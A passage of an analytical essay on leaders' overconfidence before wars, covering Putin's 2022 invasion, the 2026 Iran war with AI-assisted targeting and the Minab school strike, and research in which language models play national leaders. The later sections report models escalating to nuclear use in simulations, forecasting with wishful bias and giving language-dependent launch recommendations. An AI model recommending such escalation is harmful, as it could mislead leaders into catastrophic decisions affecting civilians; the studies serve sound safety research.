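A rival explanation is that Putin judged the information he had reasonably well, but the information was bad. A very small group of officials drew up the plan under his direction. Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff did not know about the invasion until days before it began. Specialists contributed technical judgments without knowing what they were for, so they could not warn that the force was too small for its tasks. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that an independent team had tried to find flaws in the plan.

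The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency, planned the occupation using large surveys in which Ukrainians seemed politically apathetic, distrusted their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. The FSB could have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate answers, because someone who tells a pollster in peacetime that he distrusts the government may still fight when a foreign army arrives.

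FSB officials also knew which conclusion Putin favoured. In July 2021, the month the FSB expanded its Ukraine section to plan the occupation, he published an essay describing Ukrainians as friendly to Russia and part of the same civilisation. An official whose findings contradicted the essay would have had to tell the president he was wrong. We can't tell whether anyone changed a report for this reason.

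The army gave reassuring advice too. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, vouched for Russia's military strength, and his assurances helped convince the security services that their plan would work. He told foreign officials that he commanded the world's second most powerful army, and British officers that Russia had matched the United States in conventional forces. These remarks matter less than his private assurances, because a general may boast to foreigners to intimidate them.

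CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* attributes Russia's failure partly to poor planning, serious logistical problems and low combat readiness. Corruption can hide such weaknesses. An officer who has sold his unit's fuel, or kept the money meant for repairs, has a reason to report that his vehicles are ready. His superiors may pass the report on in good faith. Officers who have stolen nothing could also file false reports, because the Russian military rewards dishonest reporting, according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues.

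Some bad news did reach Putin. In November 2021 President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn him that an invasion would have disastrous economic and political consequences. According to *A war foretold*, Burns and Putin spoke by telephone. Burns and the American ambassador also warned Nikolai Patrushev, one of Putin's closest advisers. Massicot (2023) reports that Patrushev did not discuss the invasion, and that Burns took his manner to mean that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted.

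Putin knew about the threat of sanctions, though he may have thought it was a bluff. But CIA Director William Burns was unlikely to correct Putin's view of the Russian army, because the CIA also expected that army to win.

### Why a selfish adviser might support a bad gamble

Advisers can have a less obvious reason than flattery to mislead a leader. In *Rational Sycophants and Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the complexity researcher Scott Page explain why advisers might support a policy they expect to do harm, even if the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally.

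According to Ford School's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), an adviser's interests depend on whether a policy works, while the country's interests also depend on how much it gains or loses. This difference matters when a policy usually turns out well but does harm on average because its rare failures are so terrible.

Suppose a war has a 90% chance of bringing a country a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of bringing it a loss of 200. On average the country loses 11 (a gain of 9 minus a loss of 20), so the leader should not fight. Suppose also that an adviser who supports the war gains one point of influence if it succeeds and loses one if it fails. On average he gains 0.8 points (0.9 minus 0.1), so if he cares only about his career, he will recommend the war.

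More generally, if the chance of success is *p* and the adviser gains *r* from success and loses *r* from failure, supporting the policy is worth (2*p* − 1) × *r* to him. This is positive whenever success is more likely than failure, however bad the failure would be. The size of *r* does not change his advice, so a harsher leader who raises the reward and the punishment equally will get the same recommendation.

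If the adviser instead received a hundredth of whatever the country gained or lost, he would lose 0.11 on average and advise against the war. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) describes a similar problem among forecasters with no stake in the result, who have reason to bet on likely events of little importance and ignore unlikely disasters. But making advisers share the losses has limits, because no individual can pay for even a small part of a national catastrophe.

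Success makes the problem worse. Imagine a second war that also has a 90% chance of gaining 10, but would lose only 10 if it failed. It gains 8 on average, so it is a sound choice. A leader who wins either war gains 10, so he can't tell from the result which gamble he took. If he takes five gambles like the first, there is a 59% chance that all of them succeed, even though the country loses 55 on average. An adviser who supported all five would then look right every time, and a colleague who opposed them would look wrong. The leader may promote the adviser who endangered the country and ignore the colleague.

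In this example, a loss of 200 would finally show the leader which war they had chosen. Axelrod and Page focus on long-tailed distributions, where most results are moderate and a few are extreme. A single result from such a distribution, good or bad, shows little about how much worse things could have been. They conclude that a leader may be unable to tell rational sycophancy from wise advice even after seeing the outcome.

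They recommend judging advisers by the depth and coherence of their reasoning, and formally considering worst cases in every decision. They admit that leaders will find it hard not to reward advice that turned out well.

### Does the model fit the invasion?

In the model, rational sycophants support policies that will probably succeed. The invasion failed, but a Russian official in early 2022 could reasonably have expected it to succeed, since the CIA did. Russia had also taken Crimea in 2014 with almost no fighting, which may have made advisers who favoured force look wise.

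There is no good evidence for the other condition, that Putin's advisers privately expected the war to do Russia more harm than good on average. To judge that, they would have had to consider what would happen if the plan failed, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did. Gerasimov and the FSB's planners may have believed what they told Putin.

Axelrod himself suggests a simpler mechanism. He says that Putin, like the American president in 2026, rewards advisers who agree with him and punishes those who don't, and that this probably contributed to unwarranted optimism about the attack. An adviser would then support even a plan he expected to fail, if disagreeing was more dangerous to him than the plan's failure. This ordinary flattery under pressure requires neither a long tail nor a likely success. The model's distinct contribution is to show that a leader could stop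 punishing disagreement and still get bad advice.

### Putin's own part

Even if Putin's advisers misled him, he could have allowed for their motives. Suppose he thought the plan had a 50% chance of being sound. If his advisers would endorse every sound plan and, out of fear, 95% of unsound ones, their support should have raised his estimate only to about 51%. If it made him nearly certain, he failed to account for their fear, and bad information would have misled him only because of that failure.

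Putin's belief that Ukrainians would not resist is the part of his error least likely to have come from bad information. An essay published under his name expressed a version of it before the FSB had finished its planning, and on the second day of the invasion he publicly appealed to Ukrainian soldiers not to resist. But the essay may have been propaganda, and earlier intelligence reports may have shaped it. The belief was also about the enemy's will to fight, so it is not a positive illusion in Taylor and Brown's sense. His confidence in the Russian army is closer to one, but it is more likely to have come from bad information, because Gerasimov had vouched for the army and foreign experts also overestimated it.

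His conduct after the first attack failed might help to distinguish between the two explanations. If false reports had been the main problem, he should have lowered his aims once the fighting showed that the reports were wrong. He did so to some extent, as Russia gave up on Kyiv and concentrated on Donbas. But after a debate through April, his government decided against mobilising more of the population, despite enormous losses. Johnson considers Russia's persistence even more striking evidence of overconfidence than the invasion. But that persistence could equally reflect a preference for gambling over accepting a certain loss, like Japan's in 1941, or a fear of admitting failure at home.

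Historians lack records of what Putin's advisers told him and whether he rejected any warnings. Without them, the best-supported criticism is that he directed a plan that almost nobody was allowed to see, which excluded the people most able to find its faults.

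## The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day they killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of AI. More than nine months later, the war has not ended. We know much more about what President Donald Trump heard before he went to war than about what Putin heard, because people familiar with Trump's meetings have talked to reporters.

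### What the two leaders expected

The fullest account of the decision is a New York Times report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave Trump a presentation in the White House that portrayed victory as almost certain. American intelligence officers checked his claims overnight and reported the next day. They thought the United States and Israel could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but considered Netanyahu's hopes for a popular uprising and a new secular government detached from reality.

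| What Netanyahu's team suggested | American views before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An attack could kill Khamenei | Achievable | He died on the first day, and his son succeeded him |
| Bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks | Achievable, according to Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Iran was still striking American forces in the region in November |
| Iran would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz | General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that it might | The strait, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, effectively closed to tankers |
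| Iran was unlikely to hit American interests in nearby countries | Vice President JD Vance doubted that anyone could predict its retaliation | A drone strike killed American soldiers in Kuwait in the first week |
| Bombing could help Iranians overthrow their government | "Farcical", according to CIA director John Ratcliffe | The Islamic Republic survived |

Trump did not rely on the least plausible of these predictions. He said regime change would be "their problem" and was still interested in killing Iran's leaders and dismantling its armed forces. At the last meeting before the attack, on 26 February, he said Iran must not get a nuclear weapon or be able to fire missiles at Israel and across the region.

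Trump expected a short war. On 1 March he said, "Well, we intended four to five weeks", and the next day he added that the United States could go on far longer (Sherman, 2026, *How long will the Iran war last?*). One of his aides said the Pentagon estimated four to six weeks (Judson, 2026, *Pentagon sees Iran war lasting up to six weeks, Trump aide says*).

This forecast was accurate for the bombing campaign, since Trump agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, 38 days after the first strikes. But it was badly wrong about the war as a whole. American officials had made a similar mistake in Iraq in 2003, when they judged the battle well but misjudged its aftermath.

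### Warnings that Trump heard

Caine told Trump that a major campaign would drastically reduce American stocks of weapons, including missile interceptors. He also stressed how hard it would be to secure the Strait of Hormuz. Trump dismissed the danger to the strait because he assumed Iran's government would give in first. Vance warned of regional chaos and heavy casualties, and told Trump at the final meeting that the war was a bad idea but he would support it.

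These accounts appeared in April, after Iran had blocked the strait, and anonymous officials have good reason to present themselves as early doubters. An earlier New York Times account, carried by The News, also reported Caine's caution, but it said that few advisers voiced opposition and that Vance argued any attack should "go big and go fast". The later account says Vance argued for overwhelming force once he thought Trump was set on war, which reconciles the two versions.

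Like Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs, Trump heard clear objections but seems to have misread his military advice. Caine would not say whether he favoured attacking. He might warn about one part of the operation and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. He meant these as separate points, but Trump appeared to think the supply of bombs cancelled out the warning. Trump also kept the planning group so small that it excluded the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage any disruption to oil supplies.

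Trump's confidence came partly from recent successes. Iran had responded weakly when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January 2026 American commandos had captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew that a war with Iran would turn out well, Trump replied, "Because it always is."

Two successes should have raised his confidence only a little. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that American operations succeed 90% of the time or 60% of the time. After two successes, the chance that the higher figure was right would rise from 50% to 69%, and his estimate of the next operation's chance of success would rise from 75% to 81%. Even that small increase assumes that the next operation would be similar to the first two. Neither the raid in Venezuela nor the bombing in June had tested whether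 the United States could keep a strait open against a government fighting for its survival.

Netanyahu also had an argument for war that did not depend on an easy victory. He said that waiting would let Iran produce more missiles and protect its nuclear programme, so attacking would only get harder. Moltke had reasoned similarly about Russia before 1914. A president who accepted this argument might attack even if he expected a long and difficult war, but Trump's own advisers said he expected a quick one.

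### What Iran's leaders misjudged

Iran's leaders made at least one disastrous mistake. In late February, while American forces were gathering in the region, Khamenei planned to meet other senior officials above ground and in daylight. American and Israeli intelligence found out, and the two countries attacked earlier than planned because they could kill so many leaders at once. The Iranians presumably did not expect an attack that week, perhaps because their negotiators were still talking to the Americans.

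In those talks, Iran rejected an offer of free nuclear fuel for the life of its programme, calling it an assault on its dignity. Its leaders may have thought Trump was bluffing, or they may have expected war and preferred it to giving up uranium enrichment. No inside account of the discussions in Tehran has appeared that would show which.

They later declared victory too early. On 17 June the American and Iranian governments signed a deal to end the war, which Iran called "a declaration of America's defeat", according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says deal to end Mideast war 'declaration of US defeat'* (2026). Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026) judges that the 60-day truce that came with the deal held for little more than a week. Turse's *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026) reported that the ceasefire was collapsing again by 8 July.

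### Success or quagmire?

In early December 2026 the United States was blockading Iran by sea, and ships near the Strait of Hormuz were still coming under attack. On 4 December Trump warned that he could resume strikes if the two sides did not reach a lasting agreement. The next day Ratcliffe predicted that the blockade would dry up Iran's oil revenue by the end of the month. One analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue* thinks the blockade is working and that Iran has little left except the hope that attacks on ships will succeed. Another doubts that Iran is so weak and suggests it may have used the lull to strengthen its forces.

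Each government seems to be waiting for the other to give way first. This is close to the mutual optimism that Blainey described, which can start a war and may also prolong this one.

The administration says the campaign succeeded. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says his forces achieved their military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Trump said on 31 March that Iran had no navy or air force left and would need 15 to 20 years to rebuild, Fox News reported in *President Trump suggests US will finish in Iran* (2026). He also claimed "regime change", because so many of Iran's leaders were dead. In November he said that the United States controlled the Strait of Hormuz and that the blockade was severely damaging Iran's economy, according to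 The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens renewed strikes on Iran*.

James Lindsay, a specialist in American foreign policy, calls the war a quagmire. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?*, published on 30 September, he argues that the administration never fully examined the war it was starting or decided what it wanted to accomplish. He also says it never asked how Iran could try to neutralise the American military's overwhelming advantage.

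If the reporting is right, his last charge is too strong. Caine warned of the danger to the strait before the war, and everyone at the February meeting with Netanyahu understood that Iran could build missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could build interceptors. Trump knew about these problems and discounted them, which is harder to excuse than failing to ask.

### How Maven worked

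The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it worked in this war:

1. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
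2. It produced lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and ranked them by importance.
3. It suggested which unit should attack each target, by what route and with which weapons. Officers could choose a strike by clicking on a screen.
4. After an attack, it could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Anthropic's language model Claude had been part of the system since late 2024. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

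The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They included more than 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Maven supported almost all the strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Cooper said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. A general said warnings of Iranian threats reached pilots in two or three seconds, down from twenty or thirty minutes.

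The number of strikes does not measure how much AI added. Maven helped with nearly all of them, but planners could have chosen many fixed sites years earlier without it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets American forces would have hit in the same period with older methods.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The Trump administration had not accepted blame when Associated Press (2026) investigated the attack in July, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

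Most accounts agree that the original error was in American records, which still listed the building, once part of a military base, as a military site. The Decoder reports that an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but the analyst's note never reached the main targeting database. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

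People disagree about why nobody caught the mistake that led to the 2026 strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials said the mistake was probably ordinary human error and unlikely to have come from new technology (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in the Oman Observer). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reaches a similar conclusion. It notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

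Later reports described a larger role for AI. In September, Pentagon investigators reportedly blamed old images, poor intelligence and excessive reliance on AI. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

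CNN's sources gave almost the opposite account, saying that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). If so, some staff trusted software too little. Both accounts could be true, since they may concern different programs and people.

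A planner working by hand from the same database could also have chosen the school. AI therefore made the disaster more likely only if slower planning would have included a new check of the site, or if staff skipped that check because they trusted Maven to do it. Skipping it for that reason would be automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments on AI advice. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such tragedies often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

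Speed alone did not make it impossible to check the targets. In one eight-hour day, 125 analysts could review 1,000 fixed sites at an hour per site, and the military had been preparing for weeks.

### Did AI influence the decision to go to war?

No public evidence shows that AI influenced the decision to go to war. The detailed accounts of the meetings attribute the decision to Netanyahu's presentation, Trump's instincts and his confidence in American forces, and do not mention AI. The officers who checked Netanyahu's claims overnight may have used AI tools, but nobody has reported that they did. If they did, they still correctly rejected the most hopeful claims.

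AI could have influenced the decision indirectly. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy that would bring a new era of American dominance, and he became the cabinet's strongest supporter of the war. He may have thought that striking 1,000 targets in a day would bring Iran to terms. But he may also have favoured the war for other reasons. At the final meeting, he argued that the United States would have to deal with Iran eventually and might as well do it now.

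### O'Hanlon's warning about new technology

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI could cause wars by creating false hopes of an easy victory. An aggressor often believes it has acquired a new military technology before its enemy, and plans for a rapid victory around it. O'Hanlon thinks AI may be especially likely to create such hopes because it speeds up war and attacks on command systems. For example, it could seem to offer a quick way to kill an enemy's leaders.

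O'Hanlon's examples include Germany in 1914, which was overconfident because of its railways and arms industry. Defeating France gave Hitler too much faith in German technology and fighting skill, and he attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats for his troops. Early theorists of air power expected bombing to terrorise whole populations into surrender. The United States relied on helicopters and bombers in Vietnam, and on precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. O'Hanlon also includes Putin's attack on Ukraine, which he thinks may have followed from the easy seizure of Crimea.

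These cases support a warning against expecting quick victory better than they support a theory that technology makes leaders overconfident. For Hitler and Putin, an earlier easy victory seems to have mattered at least as much as any new weapon. Moltke seriously doubted that a war would be short, despite Germany's railways. Leaders can also be overconfident without a technological lead. Lindsay points out that Thomas Jefferson expected the conquest of Canada in 1812 to be "a mere matter of marching", but the British held it.

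O'Hanlon accepts that rapid victories sometimes happen, but he does not compare how often leaders with a technological lead were right with how often they were wrong. The Gulf War of 1991 would count against him, because American forces had much better technology and their planners overestimated casualties.

The Iran war fits part of O'Hanlon's argument well. The attackers began by killing the enemy's leader, as he feared AI might tempt someone to do, and Trump expected a quick result. But according to the reporting, Trump's confidence came from his successes in Venezuela and in the bombing of June 2025, not from a new technology. Superior technology probably contributed to both successes, so it may have encouraged him indirectly. The hope that killing Khamenei would bring down the government was also wrong in a different way from Germany's hopes in 1914. Germany's plan failed on the battlefield,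 whereas the strike killed Khamenei but the Islamic Republic survived.

### Targets, battles and political aims

A technological lead can help a country destroy targets, win battles and achieve its political aims, but success at one of these does not guarantee the next. The United States clearly succeeded in destroying targets. It also won most of the battles, even allowing for exaggeration in Trump's claims about Iran's navy and air force. But Iran still shot down two American aircraft in early April and could threaten shipping.

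Even a small surviving force can close a strait. If Iran began with 1,000 weapons capable of hitting a ship and the United States destroyed 95% of them, the remaining 50 would let Iran hit one ship a week for almost a year. With 100 tankers trying to pass each week, each would face a 1% risk of being hit on every trip. Many owners would keep their ships away, so the strait would stay closed even though the United States had won nearly every engagement.

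Trump's statements suggest he confused these kinds of success. On 11 March he told Axios that the war would end soon because there was "practically nothing left to target". O'Connor reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington he had mostly exhausted his list of targets, yet Iran had not given in. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Trump had political reasons to sound confident, so his public claims are weaker evidence of his beliefs than the private remarks his advisers reported.

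The political results are poor so far. After talks failed in April, Trump said that the nuclear question was "the only point that really mattered" and that it remained unsettled. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the question was still unresolved in late August and that the war was draining American weapons stocks, as Caine had warned. Netanyahu had predicted in February that Iran would be too weak to use the Strait of Hormuz as leverage, but in July he told Trump that it was the only leverage Iran had left (Axios' *Inside Bibi's pivotal White House meeting with Trump* (2026)).

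## Language models playing national leaders in simulated crises

A leader who distrusts his own optimism could ask an AI system how a war would go. This would help only if the system's estimate were better than his. Large language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of confident writing about war, so they may have learned our errors too.

Researchers have tested this mostly by having models play national leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that all five models they studied escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models more aggressive.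 Newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more detailed test, which he describes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, though he does not expect anyone to let a chatbot launch missiles.

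### Payne's tournament

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, while State Beta had a bigger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models went through the same steps without seeing what the other was about to do:

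1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, judged whether its rival's words were credible and rated its own ability to forecast.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low.
3. **Public signal.** It announced what it intended to do.
4. **Private action.** It chose what it would really do, which could differ from the signal, and explained how this choice related to its forecast.

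The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, usually in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a territorial lead of 5 points won the game outright. Some scenarios also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one.

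At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a player can judge its chances accurately and still use nuclear weapons. The forecasts are more useful, because Payne could compare each one with what the rival did.

### How well the models forecast their rivals

| Model | Average error, in points | Average direction of error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
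|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Only GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals' aggression. It kept forecasting restraint despite mounting evidence to the contrary, which Payne calls classic wishful thinking. Jagow made a similar mistake in 1914 when he predicted that Britain would stay neutral. Gemini tended to overestimate aggression, and Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly balanced. The three models therefore had no shared bias, but a leader's view of his enemy could depend on which company's model he consulted.

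The scoring scale makes these averages hard to interpret. All the diplomatic and conventional actions score between 3 and 100, while the nuclear ones score between 125 and 1,000. A model that forecast border incursions (50) and then faced all-out conventional war (100) was within 50 points, so its forecast counts as accurate. A model that forecast a threat against the enemy's cities (850) and then faced a final nuclear warning (950) was off by 100 points, although these actions are next to each other on the list.

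The forecasts also concern the enemy's behaviour, so they don't show whether the models overrated their own side. The models had little room to overrate their armies, because the software showed them their share of conventional and nuclear power on every turn. Payne didn't ask them to estimate their chance of winning. The volunteers in the 2006 war game did predict how they would finish, so that game is a better test of overestimation.

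### A winning position at turn 11

Claude's worst misjudgment came in Standoff, a scenario with a limit of 12 turns. At turn 11 it led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points and was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that its rival's "resolve may be cracking". It forecast that GPT-5.2 would set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration (250). Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities (850) and won outright.

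Claude could have worked out the danger from the rules. GPT-5.2 was about to lose, so even a gamble with a 20% chance of success was better than waiting. Claude wrote that desperation might override its rival's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but its forecast did not reflect this. In another game with a deadline, Claude expected GPT-5.2 to continue a conventional offensive on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon and won.

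Gemini made the same mistake. In one game it wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, but then forecast only another threat. In a second game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19 it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war. A forecaster who expected continued restraint would have been right for most of the game but wrong on the decisive turn. Good average accuracy is therefore not enough for a leader, because the forecast may matter most when the enemy is about to change its behaviour.

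We should be careful with the details of single games. According to the paper's results, GPT-5.2 won all three of its deadline games against Claude, but according to a note in an appendix, Claude won one of them.

The models also shared a bias from Kahneman and Renshon's list, the tendency to blame an opponent's character for its hostile acts. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been accidental, and the rivals treated these escalations as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was inclined to escalate. That conclusion was partly reasonable, since accidents were rare and GPT-5.2 had no direct evidence of one. But a model that knew accidents could happen should have given the possibility some weight.

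### Admitting overconfidence and escalating anyway

On turn 6 of its game against itself, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation and that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics". On the same turn, it threatened the other side's cities with nuclear attack. Payne concludes that self-awareness did not restrain Claude and may even have encouraged it to take risks.

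Claude's remark may have been about the weaknesses of the president it was playing, rather than its own. Payne gave each model a leader to play and required it to assess its own thinking on every turn. He described Alpha's president as a Harvard-educated man with an "intellectual approach to strategy". Similarly, Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability a tool when it was playing Beta's leader, whom Payne had described as unpredictable.

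The escalation may also have been a good move. If Claude was playing Alpha, as the word "intellectual" suggests, it was close to defeat on turn 5 and won on turn 7 by threatening nuclear strikes on cities.

Admitting possible overconfidence is useful only if it changes an estimate. A player who thinks a threat has an 80% chance of working, and suspects this is too high, might lower the figure to 60% and then compare the threat with the alternatives again. The threat may still be the best choice if the alternative is almost certain defeat. Claude gave a general warning about its judgment but no revised estimate, so we can't tell whether the warning affected its decision. Friedman's officials did become somewhat less certain after reading about other people's overconfidence.

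Payne collected the models' self-ratings partly to compare them with actual performance, but neither the paper nor its appendices report that comparison. He calls GPT-5.2's self-appraisals accurate based on a few quoted remarks. Because he has published his full results, other researchers could check whether forecasts that a model marked "high confidence" came true more often than those it marked "low". This check would not measure overprecision exactly, because "high" does not specify a probability.

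A study by Don Moore, who helped separate the three kinds of overconfidence, should provide a more direct test. In *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guessed how others had answered a survey, then estimated their own and others' scores, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform. This lets Moore measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in both. The platform was accepting predictions of the results until 30 November 2026.

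### What the rules rewarded

No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

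The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. A side lost territory when it acted more mildly than its rival, territory decided the winner, and players earned nothing for avoiding a nuclear war. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies, invite challenges around the world or lead to certain destruction. Under these conditions, a player with perfectly accurate beliefs might never concede. But real leaders hear similar warnings from hawkish advisers, and a model that accepts them without question would do little to correct them.

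*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a game that supports this explanation. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute, and the AI players set their own aims. They avoided war, and avoided it again in a second version that gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

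League and Dawson suggest that the players' objectives cause escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had attributed it to the models' training texts, which they think contain much more about threats and deterrence than about ending crises. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players could also make any move, while Payne's chose from a list. But the same models became much more aggressive when their instructions changed, and nothing suggests that they had become more optimistic about winning.

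Payne's most striking result is hard to interpret. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and it became far more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne attributes the change to time pressure, but he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. In one, an enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and, according to the instructions, only a pre-emptive strike could prevent destruction. The sample is also small. A player with an even chance of winning each game would lose four in a row one time in sixteen.

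Models can give different advice in different languages, even though the language should not matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a game, when it could launch a nuclear attack that was certain to win against an enemy that could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese. When the country was already winning comfortably, the figures were 40% and 0%.

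The language Claude reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent repeated the test in which Claude's side was winning, with the question still in English but with an added instruction to reason in either English or Japanese. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without either instruction, it had launched in 40%. Its reasoning in Japanese referred more often to moral duty and the loss of life, which the question never mentioned.

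The launch was certain to succeed, so this result doesn't measure overconfidence. But it shows that a model's recommendation may depend on more than the facts of the case. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and situation, even when it was already winning. Yet in Payne's tournament it was the most restrained of the three models when there was no deadline, and it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. A government that tested GPT-5.2 in only one of these games could get a very misleading impression of it.

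### AI forecasters level with professionals

AI systems do much better when people ask them for a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. By summer 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

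Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. In August, AI programs held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

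Forecasters who are often certain and wrong do badly in such contests, so an AI system as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey could hardly match professionals. But AI programs vary a great deal in quality. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 AI programs lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, and that individual professionals still took the top four places. The best programs are usually built specifically for forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

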